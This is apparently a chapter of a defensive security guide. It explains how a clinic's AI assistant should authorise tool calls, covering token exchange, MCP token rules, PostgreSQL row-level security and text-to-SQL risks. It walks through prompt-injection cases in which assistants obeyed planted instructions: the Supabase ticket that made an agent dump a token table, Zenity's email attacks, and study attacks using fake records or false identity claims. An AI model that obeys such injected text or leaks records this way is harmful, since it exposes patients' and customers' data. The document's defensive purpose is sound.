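
`iss` identifies the server that issued the token, and `exp` is its expiry time. The appointments service verifies the signature, audience, expiry time and scope. It then takes the patient number from `sub` and refuses a request for 4418. The model writes none of these values and never receives the token.

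The final comparison is essential because the `appointments:read` scope doesn't specify whose appointments can be read. A service that checked only the scope would let Dana read every patient's appointments. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists relying on a token's scopes without further authorisation checks as a common mistake.

The actor token is optional. If the application leaves it out, the new token identifies only Dana, and the appointments service can't distinguish the assistant from Dana acting directly. Jones and colleagues call this impersonation. With both tokens, the authorisation server can issue a token that identifies both Dana and the assistant, which they call delegation. Delegation lets the clinic allow fewer actions through the chat than through the website, and lets an investigator later tell chat requests from website requests.

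Dana's original token can also contain a `may_act` field that names who may act for Dana. The authorisation server can use this field to refuse an exchange by any other program. The server should also require the requesting program to authenticate. Otherwise, anyone who stole Dana's token could exchange it for other tokens.

An application can easily request more access than it needs. If it uses one exchange to request the appointments scope for one service and the bills scope for another, the request covers both scopes at both services. Two separate exchanges avoid this. The standard also doesn't guarantee that the new token is narrower than the old one, so the clinic has to configure its authorisation server to refuse a scope that Dana's original token didn't include.

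Logging out may not cancel the new token either. The exchange creates no lasting link between the original token and the new one, so each system has to provide its own way of cancelling the new one. Beede found a similar problem in the Slack test, where access to GitHub continued after someone had explicitly disconnected it. A short lifetime limits the damage. In one example from Jones and colleagues, the new token lasts a minute, which is long enough to look up an appointment.

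### Why a tool server should not pass the token on

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) prohibits forwarding Dana's original token to each service, although that would be simpler. *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), part of the protocol's July revision, requires an MCP server to reject any token that wasn't issued for it. If the server needs data from another API, it must use a separate token for that API rather than pass on the one it received.

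Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes several risks in how servers handle tokens. If many services accept the same token, an attacker who breaks into one can use that token at the others. Logs may attribute a request to the wrong program. If a server forwards tokens without checking them, a thief can use it to reach the data behind it.

Some MCP servers have forwarded the client's token to the API behind them, although the MCP specification forbids it. *Token passthrough violates MCP specification*, a bug report, describes this behaviour in a server called rmcp-openapi-server. Apollo's *Limitations*, documentation for another MCP server, acknowledges the same behaviour and defends it, arguing that many companies' APIs need the user's identity to decide what that user may see and that a service account would hide that identity.

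That is a good argument against using a service account, but token exchange meets the same need. The new token still identifies Dana and names the API as its audience. But the API's authorisation server has to support the exchange, and the developer of an MCP server often has no control over that.

MCP doesn't guarantee any of this protection. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional. Servers that run on the user's machine and exchange messages directly with the application should take their credentials from the local environment instead. If a developer puts a service account's password there, every call carries that account's permissions.

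The rules encourage a program to start with few scopes and request more when a server refuses a call for lack of permission. But if the server doesn't specify which scopes a request needs, the program asks for every scope on the server's published list. A server that publishes all its scopes can therefore cause programs to obtain broader tokens than they need.

### Standards for identifying agents

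The `act` field can record that an assistant acted for Dana, but companies don't all fill it in the same way. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a common form to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. The token would separately identify the registered application, the person who gave permission and the agent acting for that person. If the clinic ran a booking agent and a billing agent behind one chat window, the log would show which agent had opened a record.

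This is an individual's draft, which anyone may submit, and the April 2026 version expired on 1 November. NIST's work is also at an early stage. Its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for AI agents in February 2026 to collect comments on a possible project. The paper sets no requirements.

Dantuluri and Sundi compared nine existing standards and related technologies against eight requirements for controlling agents and found that none met all eight. They rate token exchange as good at recording who delegated to whom, but only partly able to ensure that each new token has narrower permissions than the last. Other standards tie a token to the program that received it. All the ratings are based on their own reading of the specifications. A clinic can combine these standards and technologies now, although products from different companies may implement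 them differently.

### Limiting the rows inside the database

The clinic can add a check inside the database as well. PostgreSQL, a popular open-source database, supports row-level security, in which a policy limits the rows that a query can return. This policy compares each row's `patient_id` with a value that the application sets on the connection:

```sql
ALTER TABLE appointments ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
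ALTER TABLE appointments FORCE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY own_appointments ON appointments
  FOR SELECT
  USING (
    patient_id =
      nullif(current_setting('app.patient_id', true), '')::bigint
  );
```

For each lookup, the tool takes the patient number from the session, puts it in the first blank and then runs its usual query:

```sql
BEGIN;
SELECT set_config('app.patient_id', ?, true);
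SELECT starts_at, clinician
FROM appointments
WHERE starts_at >= ?;
COMMIT;
```

The second query has no condition on the patient number, but it returns only Dana's rows because PostgreSQL applies the policy to it. If the tool instead requested 4418, no row could satisfy both the query's condition and the policy's, so Dana would get an empty result. The policy therefore protects patients when a developer forgets a condition in one of many queries. It can still fail in at least three ways.

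**A table's owner normally bypasses its policies**, according to PostgreSQL's documentation. Developers can easily miss this because they often use the same account to create the tables and run the application. The policy then has no effect on the application's queries. The `FORCE` line in the example applies the policy to the owner too.

Even `FORCE` doesn't apply row-level security to superusers, who have full control of the database, or to accounts with the `BYPASSRLS` attribute. The owner can also switch row-level security off. The clinic's tool should therefore connect through an account that owns no tables and has neither privilege. Tests should use the same account, because the policy would not apply to an administrator.

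Opening a database connection takes time, so applications usually keep a pool of open connections and reuse them. PlanetScale, a database company, points out that a pooling program hides which client sent a query, so developers often put the user's number in a setting like `app.patient_id`. When the connection is reused, it still has the last user's value.

PostgreSQL's `SET` command keeps a value for the whole database session by default, and that session can outlast Dana's request. Suppose Dana's request sets the value to 4417 and returns the connection to the pool. If another patient's request then picks up that connection and runs code that doesn't set the value, the policy still compares rows with 4417, and the other patient receives Dana's appointments. To prevent this, fastapi-tenancy, a Python library for applications that serve several customers, uses `SET LOCAL`, which limits the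 value to one transaction. The `true` in the `set_config` call above does the same.

If other code has already set a value for the whole session, that value returns when the transaction ends, so the application should never use the session-wide form for this setting. If there was no earlier value, the setting may be empty text after the transaction. Johnston (2023) agreed on PostgreSQL's bug list that this behaviour needed better documentation. The `nullif` in the policy turns empty text into a missing value, which matches no patient, so a request that doesn't set the number gets no rows.

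**Model-written SQL can change the value.** The policy relies on the application to set `app.patient_id`, but PostgreSQL doesn't prevent other SQL from changing it. *set_config() documentation clarification*, a PostgreSQL mailing list discussion, shows that an ordinary `SELECT` can change a setting with a dot in its name. If the tool runs whatever SQL the model writes, an injection could make the model change the patient number before reading the table. The policy would then allow access to another patient's rows. A read-only connection doesn't prevent this, because changing a setting doesn't write to any table.

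A separate database login for each patient would be stronger, because the policy would depend on the login instead of a setting that can be changed. But each login needs its own connection, which becomes impractical with thousands of patients. If the application logs in through a shared account and then switches to Dana's, the model's SQL may be able to switch back. Row-level security works best with queries that a developer wrote in advance.

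A tool that books appointments also needs rules for adding rows, because the example's policy covers only reading. If a policy for all commands has a `USING` condition but no `WITH CHECK` condition, PostgreSQL applies the `USING` condition to new rows as well. Bytebase's *Common Postgres Row-Level-Security footguns* incorrectly warns that such a policy lets users insert rows they can't see. Writing both conditions is still sensible because it makes the intended rule clear.

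### What a thief can do with a broad token

A delegated token protects other people's records only if its permissions are narrow. In *We don't need to hack your AI Agent*, Rehme, Piontek and Marx of the consultancy Security Research Labs (SRLabs) describe an unnamed large organisation's public AI assistant whose users' tokens had much broader permissions.

The researchers found the address of the assistant's back-end server in code that the website sent to every browser. The server still had a debugging feature switched on, so a malformed request made it return an error page containing an administrator's username and password. With these, the researchers could read every conversation between users and the assistant. They also found users' login tokens stored as plain text.

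The tokens were still valid. One had a Microsoft permission called User.Read.All, which allows a program to read the profiles of other people in the organisation. The researchers sent a sample request to confirm that it worked. The organisation, which had millions of employee accounts, has since fixed the flaws.

This token belonged to a real user, so replacing a service account with user tokens would not have helped. The attack involved no prompt injection. The employee may have been entitled to look up colleagues, but the assistant's login feature had no obvious need for the same access, and a token limited to the user's own profile would have exposed far less. The administration page also did not need to display working tokens.

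The 2025 theft of tokens from Salesloft shows the risk of one supplier holding broad access for many companies. Salesloft owned Drift, a chat assistant that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Drift held OAuth tokens that let it look up and save customer details in its clients' Salesforce accounts.

Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers used stolen Drift tokens between 8 and 18 August 2025 to copy large amounts of data from those accounts, potentially affecting more than 700 organisations. The attackers searched the data for passwords and access keys that could give them access to other systems. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August.

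These OAuth tokens worked much like service accounts, because each gave Drift access to a company's data instead of one website visitor's. A chat assistant may need to find one contact and save a new enquiry, but it rarely needs to export old support messages in bulk. Narrower permissions and limits on the number of records per request would have reduced what the attackers could take with each token.

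Most tokens work for anyone who holds them. A company can tie a token to a cryptographic key that only the legitimate program has, so that a copied token is useless without the key. In Dantuluri and Sundi's tests, this stopped an attacker who had only the token. It did not stop an attacker who could also impersonate the program that owned the token, so the key needs at least as much protection as the token.

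### When the user may do it but did not ask

A valid token shows that Dana may read a record, but not that Dana wanted the assistant to read it. This problem can arise with every design in this comparison. Bishop Fox, a security firm, points out that an instruction from untrustworthy text can lead to a successful attack even when the permissions are valid and every action is authorised.

TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part II* reports working attacks of this kind on an agent that could only read a database, one that sorted support tickets, and one that processed passports for identity checks. Each attack used only the agent's approved tools and credentials, and role-based access control raised no alert because the agent stayed within its permissions. TrendAI sells security products, but one would expect this result from a check that examines only permissions.

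The harm an injection can do depends on who is logged in. If an injection controls Dana's assistant, the assistant still can't use Dana's token to fetch patient 4418's record, but it could send Dana's own data to an outsider. A receptionist's token isn't limited to one patient's records, so an injection in a referral letter is more dangerous when the receptionist's assistant reads it.

Narrowing the token's scope can reduce the receptionist's risk. When the receptionist opens a letter about patient 4417 and asks for a summary, the application already has the patient's number. It can exchange the receptionist's token for one that permits reading only that patient's record for one minute. RFC 8693 lets each service define its own scopes, so the clinic could create one that covers a single patient. The records service would then reject a call for patient 4418's record, even though the receptionist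 could normally open it.

The application has to choose that scope before the model reads the letter, because the letter could influence a choice made by the model. Some questions also need broad access. A receptionist who asks which of tomorrow's patients haven't returned a form needs a token that covers all of them. No scope can distinguish a wanted reading of patient 4417's record from an unwanted one.

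A confirmation page like the one for changing Dana's email address can provide the missing evidence that the user intended an action. It suits occasional, important actions, such as sending a full record to another hospital. It is much weaker for routine reading, because a receptionist who opens dozens of records a day would soon approve the requests without looking, and a request to open patient 4418's record would seem normal. MCP's requests for extra scopes don't solve this, because a user who agrees once to let an assistant send files hasn't approved each later file or recipient.

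The clinic can also limit where data goes. Bishop Fox recommends network controls that allow only approved destinations. If the assistant can send records only to hospitals on the clinic's list, a letter containing injected instructions can't add the attacker's address. The letter could still make the assistant send a record to the wrong hospital on the list, so the receptionist should confirm the patient and the recipient before the record is sent.

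## Injection into database queries and API requests

The clinic's lookups so far have used queries that a developer wrote in advance, with blanks for the patient number and the date. Some programs don't separate the query from the values in this way. Suppose the clinic adds a tool that lists Dana's appointments with a particular doctor, and the developer builds the query by joining pieces of text. If Dana asks about Dr Osei, the database receives this:

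```sql
SELECT starts_at FROM appointments
WHERE patient_id = 4417 AND clinician = 'Osei'
```

SQL injection is possible when the database receives the developer's command and the user's text as a single string. For example, if a user asks about appointments with Dr O'Neill, the apostrophe ends the value early, and the query fails because the database treats "Neill" as part of the command. An attacker could put valid SQL after the apostrophe to change the query's conditions so that it returns every patient's appointments.

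Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection, but language models have no equivalent protection against prompt injection. In a parameterised query, the program sends the command with blanks in it and supplies the values separately, so the database treats an apostrophe in a name as ordinary text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains that the database engine can then never interpret the input as an instruction.

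### A valid query for the wrong person

Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by keeping data from being run as code, but they don't check whether the user is allowed to see the records they return. The clinic's original appointment lookup is parameterised, but if the tool enters 4418, another patient's number, Dana still gets that patient's appointments.

*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) describes a flaw in a public chatbot, based on an account by the tester who found it. The chatbot took an order number from the customer's message and passed it to a function that looked up the order. Neither the chatbot nor the function checked whether the customer had logged in or owned the order. The tester obtained strangers' email and delivery addresses by giving other order numbers.

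Each of those order numbers was a valid value, so a parameterised query would have returned the same rows. The numbers consisted of fixed letters and six digits, so only a million were possible, and the system didn't limit how many a person could try. The lookup needed an object-level authorisation check and, because the chatbot was public, a login.

### When the model writes the query

A fixed query answers only the questions that its developer foresaw. Dana might want to know how many times she has seen Dr Osei since March, and the clinic may have no query for that. Some developers therefore let the model write the SQL, a technique called text-to-SQL. A framework such as LangChain sends the model the question along with the names of the tables and columns. It runs the SQL that the model returns, then gives the resulting rows to the model to turn into an answer. For Dana's question, the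 model might write this:

```sql
SELECT count(*) FROM appointments
WHERE patient_id = 4417 AND clinician = 'Osei'
  AND starts_at BETWEEN '2026-03-01' AND now()
```

The model wrote the whole query, including the condition that limits it to Dana's records. If the model omits that condition or writes 4418 in it, the query is still valid, so the database will run it. Parameterising doesn't help, because the query has no placeholders for the application to fill. An attacker doesn't need to know any SQL, since the model translates a plain-language request into a working query.

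*Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025), a study of access control in language models, notes that developers of text-to-SQL models focus on producing correct queries and assume that the database's permissions will restrict access later. It describes this separation of query generation from access control as a serious risk. At the clinic, the assumption would fail if the tool connected through a service account that can read every patient's rows.

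Checking whether the question is permissible isn't enough. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (2026) counts a question as permitted if

Perm(Y\*) ⊆ Π,

where Y\* is a reference query written by an expert, Perm(Y\*) is the set of permissions that query needs, and Π is the set of permissions the user's role has. But the model's own query, Ŷ, may need more permissions than Y\*. For example, Dana may ask only for the time of an appointment, and the model may write a query that also fetches the doctor's private notes. The system therefore has to check Ŷ, the query it is about to run.

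### The 2023 experiments

*From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (Pedro, Carreira and colleagues, 2023) was the first study of how prompt injection can lead to SQL injection in text-to-SQL assistants. The researchers built a small job-listing website with a LangChain chatbot that could read and change every table, leaving the model as the only safeguard. They ran seven attacks 30 times each against GPT-3.5.

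Three attacks targeted LangChain's standard prompt, which had no security rules. Plain requests were enough every time to delete a table, change a user's phone number and list every user's details.

In the next two attacks, the prompt included added rules, one of which prohibited changes to the database. The attacker bypassed that rule with a fake record of an earlier, successful deletion, which the model then imitated.

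The other rule gave the model the logged-in user's ID and told it to return only that user's data. When user 1 asked for user 2's email address, the model wrote a query that required the user ID to be both 2 and 1. No row can meet that condition, so the query returned nothing. But when user 1 claimed to be user 2, the model left out the condition for user 1 and the database returned the address. Both attacks worked every time.

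The last two attacks used malicious text stored in a job listing. One made the chatbot give other users a false answer, and the other changed a user's email address. These attacks also succeeded every time, except that the false answer appeared in only 60% of runs when the chatbot could make several queries per question.

The researchers then tested six more models, including GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. Five of the seven models were reliable enough to run both kinds of chatbot, and all five were vulnerable to attacks that bypassed the rules in the prompt. GPT-4 was the hardest to manipulate.

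Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications*, reproduced the attacks on a second framework, LlamaIndex. They also hired two security analysts to attack five open-source applications, giving each analyst up to three hours per application. The analysts manipulated the answers of all five and made unauthorised changes through four. The fifth application's code blocked such changes.

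The researchers couldn't test the attack on another user's data because none of the five applications had a rule in its prompt about whose data a user could read. Omitting such a rule may be fine in a tool for one analyst with one database, but a developer who copied the design into a customer chat window would expose everyone's records.

The 2023 study also tested four defences:

| Defence | Attacks it stopped | Added time |
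|---|---|---|
| A database account that can only read | The attacks that change data | Negligible |
| Rewriting the model's query to cover only the user's rows | Both attacks that read other users' data | 1.87 ms |
| Putting the user's data in the prompt in advance | Both attacks that read other users' data | 0.7 ms |
| A second model that inspects query results | The attacks stored in job listings | About 0.4 s |

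Query rewriting is the most relevant of these to a clinic that wants open-ended questions. A parser, a program that analyses the structure of the query, replaces each sensitive table with a smaller query that returns only the user's rows:

```sql
-- What the model wrote
SELECT starts_at FROM appointments

-- What the database runs
SELECT starts_at FROM (
  SELECT * FROM appointments WHERE patient_id = 4417
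) AS own_appointments
```

The application takes Dana's patient ID, 4417, from the session. If the model writes a condition for patient 4418, the outer query still searches only Dana's rows and finds nothing.

If the developer puts Dana's data in the prompt, the model doesn't need to query the appointments table. But if the model can still query the table, an attacker can still try to make it do so, so the developer should also remove that access.

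In the 2025 tests, the second model flagged 99.55% of 1,120 malicious prompts, many of which another model had generated, and raised no false alarms on 150 harmless results. But it checks query results for hidden instructions, so it is unlikely to flag an ordinary appointment that belongs to another patient.

The attack success rates are no longer current because the models and the version of LangChain are long out of date. The defences that run in ordinary code remain more relevant. The researchers tested them on only a few attacks, but a correctly rewritten query returns the same rows whichever model wrote the original.

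It is unclear how much harm this kind of attack has caused. *Words Become SQL* (Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues, 2025) reports that public accounts of customer databases destroyed this way remain rare, and suggests that limited disclosure may be one reason. It also lists three officially recorded vulnerabilities in frameworks, which show that the flaw exists in released software but not how often attackers use it.

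### What the August 2026 study found

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian reviewed eight classic web flaws, including SQL injection, in applications built on language models. They concluded that in most cases the model passes the attacker's input to a component that treats the model's output as safe, and the model itself doesn't create the flaw.

Their discussion of SQL injection relies on the earlier work. Their own experiment tested server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send a request to an address the attacker can't reach directly. They built a concert-ticket assistant with one tool, which fetched any web address the model gave it. An administration service with users' records ran on the same machine and accepted requests only from that machine, so the tool could reach it but outside users could not.

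In April 2026, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tried each attack ten times on seven models. Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 Coder 480B and DeepSeek R1 disclosed the users' records every time, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview did so seven times. GPT-oss 120B never disclosed them, but it obeyed all ten requests to change data. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attack. The ten attempts took place in a single conversation, so they weren't independent. Claude's refusals, for instance, grew shorter as the request was repeated.

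The researchers then added a list of permitted addresses to the prompt, which stopped all the direct attacks on every model. Text hidden in a concert review still got Llama to fetch the records in all ten attempts, up from six without the list. The researchers took this to mean that the stricter prompt made the attack on Llama more effective. However, they had also added a false notice to the hidden text saying that the list now included the administration address, which could explain the increase.

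Simple attacks like those from 2023 failed on the newer models, though the researchers didn't try to improve the attacks. These failures are weaker evidence that newer models would resist the user who falsely claimed to be user 2, because they still often believe dishonest customers.

The experiment was possible because the tool accepted a web address from the model. A ticket assistant only needs to specify a concert. If the tool accepts only an event number and the application builds the address, the model cannot request the administration service.

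### Requests that two programs read differently

Even when the application builds the URL, a value inserted as plain text can change the request's meaning, just as the apostrophe in O'Neill can change a database query. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe an attack that used an unusual email address to read another customer's profile.

Email standards allow comments inside an address, and mail systems ignore them. The attacker's address contained a comment that looked like an extra `email` value in a web request, with the victim's address as the value. Messages sent to the attacker's address still reached the attacker, who could therefore prove control of it. The assistant then inserted the whole address, including the comment, into a request for the customer's profile. The server found two `email` values, used the victim's and returned the victim's profile.

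Neither program had misread its own format. Servers also differ in which of two repeated values they use, so a developer who tests one server may not notice the problem on another. The profile lookup can avoid it like this:

```python
# Wrong: the email address becomes part of the request's structure
requests.get(f"{API}/profile?email={email}")

# Better: the library encodes the email address as a single value
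requests.get(f"{API}/profile", params={"email": email})

# Best: the account comes from the session
requests.get(f"{API}/profile", params={"account": session["account_id"]})
```

The second version works like a parameterised query and has the same limit. It keeps the email address from adding a second value, but a user can still type another customer's ordinary address. The third version doesn't let the user choose the address.

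In another case, the assistant put an offer number into a back-end address, and the server treated the number as a file path. An attacker could upload a file as a profile picture, then supply an "offer number" that pointed to it. The assistant would read the file as a genuine offer. This attack replaced information, but a similar flaw could expose other customers' files if the server could reach them the same way.

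Strict validation would have stopped the injection. If every offer number is "OFF-" followed by four digits, the tool can reject anything else before it builds the address.

### The flaw in McKinsey's assistant

In March 2026, the security startup CodeWall reported that its AI agent had used classic SQL injection to break into Lilli, an assistant that the consulting firm McKinsey built for its employees. Lilli's language model played no part in the injection itself.

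According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the agent found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints, the addresses at which the system accepted requests. Twenty-two of them required no login, and one of those saved users' searches to the database. The developers had parameterised the values in each request, but the code inserted the field names directly into the SQL. The agent changed the field names and worked out the query's structure from the database's error messages. After 15 attempts, it began receiving real data.

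Developers can easily make the mistake of inserting column names directly into the query text, because a placeholder in a parameterised query can stand for a value but not for a column name. If a program has to accept column names, such as when a tool lets the model choose which column to sort by, it should compare each one with a fixed list.

CodeWall's AI agent found the flaw in two hours, at a cost of $20 in model usage, according to The Stack, a technology news site. The database also held Lilli's system prompts, and CodeWall says the agent could have changed them. If so, an attacker could have removed Lilli's safety instructions or altered its advice to consultants without changing its code. Storing the prompts where the search endpoint's database account had no write access would have prevented this.

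CodeWall says the agent could reach 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files and 57,000 user accounts, and that the agent read individual employees' search histories by combining the injection with a missing object-level check. McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirms the vulnerability and says the company fixed it within hours. McKinsey's investigation found no evidence that the researcher or anyone else had accessed client data or confidential client information.

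The two accounts can both be true. CodeWall's totals describe what the agent could have reached, and CodeWall says the agent accessed only the minimum needed to confirm the flaws. McKinsey's denial covers client information, not employees' data. D'Angelo notes in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* that CodeWall hasn't published the exact inputs it used, so outsiders can't verify the full scope. CodeWall also has a commercial interest, because it sells this kind of testing. But its founder told The Stack that McKinsey had read and amended the article before publication, which makes a serious error in the technical account less likely.

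### What each defence costs

*Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends parameterised queries, read-only execution and output validation against SQL injection. The first two don't stop a user from reading a patient record they aren't authorised to see, and output validation checks the record only after the database has returned it. A clinic has to judge each defence by whether it limits which rows a query can return as well as which commands it can run.

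| Defence | Does it protect another patient's row? | Flexibility lost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, reviewed queries | Yes, if the patient number comes from the session | The assistant can answer only questions that developers planned for |
| Strict validation of each argument | Not by checking the format alone, because 4418 is a valid number | Genuine values in an unexpected format fail |
| Read-only database role | No | The assistant can't book or cancel through this connection |
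| Restricted views | Yes, if each view contains only the user's rows | The assistant can't use hidden tables or columns |
| Query parsing and rewriting | Yes, if the parser finds every use of a sensitive table | The parser may reject complex but harmless queries |

Fixed queries are the best choice for most customer assistants, because customers ask about a limited range of topics. Pedro and colleagues also recommend parameterised queries or APIs over letting the model write SQL. Developers can check the logs for common questions the assistant can't answer and add queries for them.

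Read-only access prevents damage to the data but does little for privacy. Synack's *Dumping a Database with an AI Chatbot* describes an employee-data chatbot that accepted any username and ran any SQL the user requested. As proof, a tester used a read-only query to copy ten rows from a table of people. The chatbot connected as `postgres`, usually the name of an account with full control of the database, and the tester could also list files on the server.

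Read-only modes often protect less than they appear to. OSV's *CVE-2025-59333* describes an MCP server that checked whether a query began with `SELECT` but allowed a second command to follow. Another server ran each query inside a read-only transaction. Datadog Security Labs found that it accepted several commands at once, so one command could end the transaction and the next could run without the restriction. A third server, from Amazon, used an incomplete list of forbidden inputs, according to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-85787*.

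All three servers tried to enforce the restriction outside the database's own permissions. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud division, advises connecting through a database role that has only the permissions the server needs. The database then rejects a forbidden command even if the server's filter misses it. The role's read permissions should be limited as well as its write permissions, since a `SELECT` can call functions that read files on the database server.

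**Restricted views** are saved queries that the model can use like tables. A view can omit the doctor's notes and include only Dana's appointments, and the tool's database role can have access to the view but not the table behind it. However, the view needs a reliable way to identify Dana. If it relies on a setting that model-written SQL can change, it has the same weakness as row-level security.

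Hiding columns can also be too crude. *Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL* (2026) points out that some existing methods can't distinguish showing a column from using it in a condition or in a total. Suppose a clinic manager may count patients by diagnosis but may not see any individual's diagnosis. If the model can also filter by name, a count of patients called Dana Whitlock with diabetes will reveal whether Dana has it. The clinic could refuse counts that cover very few patients, but someone could still compare the counts for two larger groups that differ only by Dana.

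**Query parsing** preserves the most freedom, but it depends on the parser interpreting SQL as the database does. It might miss a sensitive table that a query reaches through a view or a function. Forkast, a news site, reports that a query got past the safety checks in Postgres MCP Pro, another database server for assistants, and argues that developers treat such checks as if they were database permissions. A parser is still useful as a second layer, as long as the database role limits the damage when the parser fails. If the parser rejects a query, the application may have to ask the model for another, which makes the user wait longer.

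If the clinic wants patients to ask open-ended questions, it could copy Dana's own rows into a temporary database and let the model write any query against that copy. The model could not reach other patients' rows, provided that ordinary code selects the rows to copy and the temporary database has no connection to the main one. The clinic would have to make a new copy for each session and delete it afterwards, and the answers Dana gets could be slightly out of date. This is practical for one patient's appointments, but much less so for a receptionist who needs the whole clinic's records.

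## Instructions hidden in stored data

Parameterised queries prevent user input from running as SQL, but the database still stores the text unchanged, and a model can read it later. Suppose someone types instructions for an AI assistant into the "reason for visit" box on a clinic's booking form, and the website saves them in the appointments table. When the receptionist asks the assistant to summarise the day's bookings, the model reads the instructions too. If the model follows them, any tool calls it makes will run with the receptionist's permissions.

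This attack is an indirect prompt injection through a stored record. In Quarkslab's test, the logged-in patient gave the assistant the malicious document himself, but the stranger at the clinic needs no account and doesn't have to be online during the attack. The stored row can also affect every employee whose assistant reads it. Support tickets, profile fields and emails carry the same risk, because people with more permissions read what people with few permissions wrote.

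### Three conditions for a leak

In *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, Willison (2025) uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three conditions that together make it possible for an injection to leak data: access to private data, exposure to text that may contain malicious instructions, and a way to send data to the attacker.

The receptionist's assistant meets all three conditions if it can open patients' records, read booking notes and send emails. If any one is missing, the stranger gets no records, but an injection can still do other damage. For example, an assistant that can't send anything out could cancel all of tomorrow's appointments.

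Developers can easily overlook the third condition, because it may not be obvious that a feature can send data out. If patients can read the notes on their bookings online, a tool that adds notes can pass data to whoever made the booking. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes another example, images in a chatbot's answer. The browser requests each image from a web address as soon as it displays the answer, and an injection can make the model put private data in that address.

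### The Supabase demonstration

Supabase runs PostgreSQL databases for developers and publishes an MCP server that lets an assistant query them. In 2025 the security firm General Analysis used an invented customer-support system to show how a customer could steal secrets from such a database. Willison quotes the firm's account, and Pomerium's *When AI Has Root* sets out the permissions of the people involved:

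| Who | Database role | What the role allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Customer, the attacker | Public role | Creating their own ticket and messages |
| Support worker | Support role | Reading and answering tickets, but no access to sensitive tables |
| Developer's assistant | `service_role` | Running any SQL on any table |

The assistant was part of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. The attack went like this:

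1. The attacker filed a support ticket. Its text addressed the assistant by name and told it to read a table called `integration_tokens`, then add the contents to the ticket as a new message.
2. The developer asked the assistant to show the latest open ticket.
3. The assistant fetched the ticket's messages, including the attacker's.
4. The model followed the instructions and wrote two SQL commands. One read every row of the token table, and the other inserted the rows into the ticket's messages.
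5. The attacker refreshed the ticket page and found the tokens in a new message.

The attacker used the same ticket to deliver the instructions and to retrieve the data. Willison notes that most attacks of this type need a user to combine several MCP servers, while Supabase's server met all three conditions by itself.

The database would have refused the same request from the support worker, whose role couldn't read the token table. Connecting the assistant through that role would have kept the tokens safe without changing the model. The assistant could still have shown the developer the ticket, which was all the developer had asked to see.

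Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) maintains that its MCP server doesn't bypass row-level security, while Willison and Pomerium write that the assistant's connection bypassed it. The disagreement is mostly about wording, because PostgreSQL still enforced its rules, but those rules exempt the `service_role` key. Supabase concedes that the server had higher privileges in this case.

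Supabase had already wrapped query results in warnings not to follow any commands inside them, checked that the attack failed even on weaker models, and experimented with classifiers that look for dangerous content. It says these measures reduced the risk but didn't eliminate it. It now mainly advises against ever connecting an AI agent directly to production data, the live data of real customers. Developers can follow this advice by working on a copy with invented records, but a clinic's receptionist can't, because the assistant needs access to the real appointments.

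Supabase also recommends turning on read-only mode by default, which runs the model's SQL as a database user that can't write. This would have blocked the insert in step 4. Willison agrees that read-only mode removes one of the three conditions but still considers the risk enormous. If the developer's assistant also has a tool that sends emails or opens web pages, the tokens can be leaked through that tool.

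Another safeguard is to require a person to approve each tool call, as most programs that connect to MCP servers do. The developer who asked to see a ticket might well have noticed a command that read the token table. But Supabase warns that users get tired of approving calls, and that the suspicious part of a long command may be off the screen.

### Zenity's customer-service agent

Zenity, a security company, attacked an agent that handled customers' emails. The company had seen a Microsoft video about an agent that McKinsey had built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's platform for building agents. According to Zenity's *AgentFlayer*, any email to a certain inbox activated McKinsey's agent, which looked up the customer's details and forwarded the request to the right employee. Zenity built a simplified replica and connected it to customer records in Salesforce.

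The researchers first sent the replica agent an email with instructions that made it reveal the names of its files and tools. They then emailed it to ask for the contents of a file listing which employee was responsible for each customer, and it replied with the whole file, about ten rows. In another email, they told it to fetch customer records with its Salesforce tool, and it sent back dozens, as many as fitted in one message. Nobody at the receiving end had to click or approve anything.

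Zenity describes this as exfiltrating the entire customer database. The email it reports contained only dozens of records, but an attacker could presumably have sent more emails to get the rest.

Microsoft received the report on 21 February 2025, rated the flaw critical and issued a fix on 24 April. It paid Zenity $8,000. Microsoft didn't explain the fix, but Zenity's tests suggested that it was mainly a classifier that filters out prompt injections. The original emails stopped working, but Zenity says a differently worded email could still succeed, though it doesn't show one that did.

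Zenity also advises companies to list the exact addresses allowed to activate an agent. That works for an internal assistant, but a customer-service inbox has to accept messages from strangers. Limiting outgoing messages would suit this agent better. Its job was to forward requests to employees, so its email tool could have blocked every address outside the company. Its Salesforce tool could also have returned only the sender's own record, once the company had verified the sender's identity.

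Researchers demonstrated both attacks on systems set up for the purpose. Neither Zenity nor Willison reports the theft of a real customer's data, and Supabase said in September 2025 that it knew of no customer who had suffered a leak through its MCP server.

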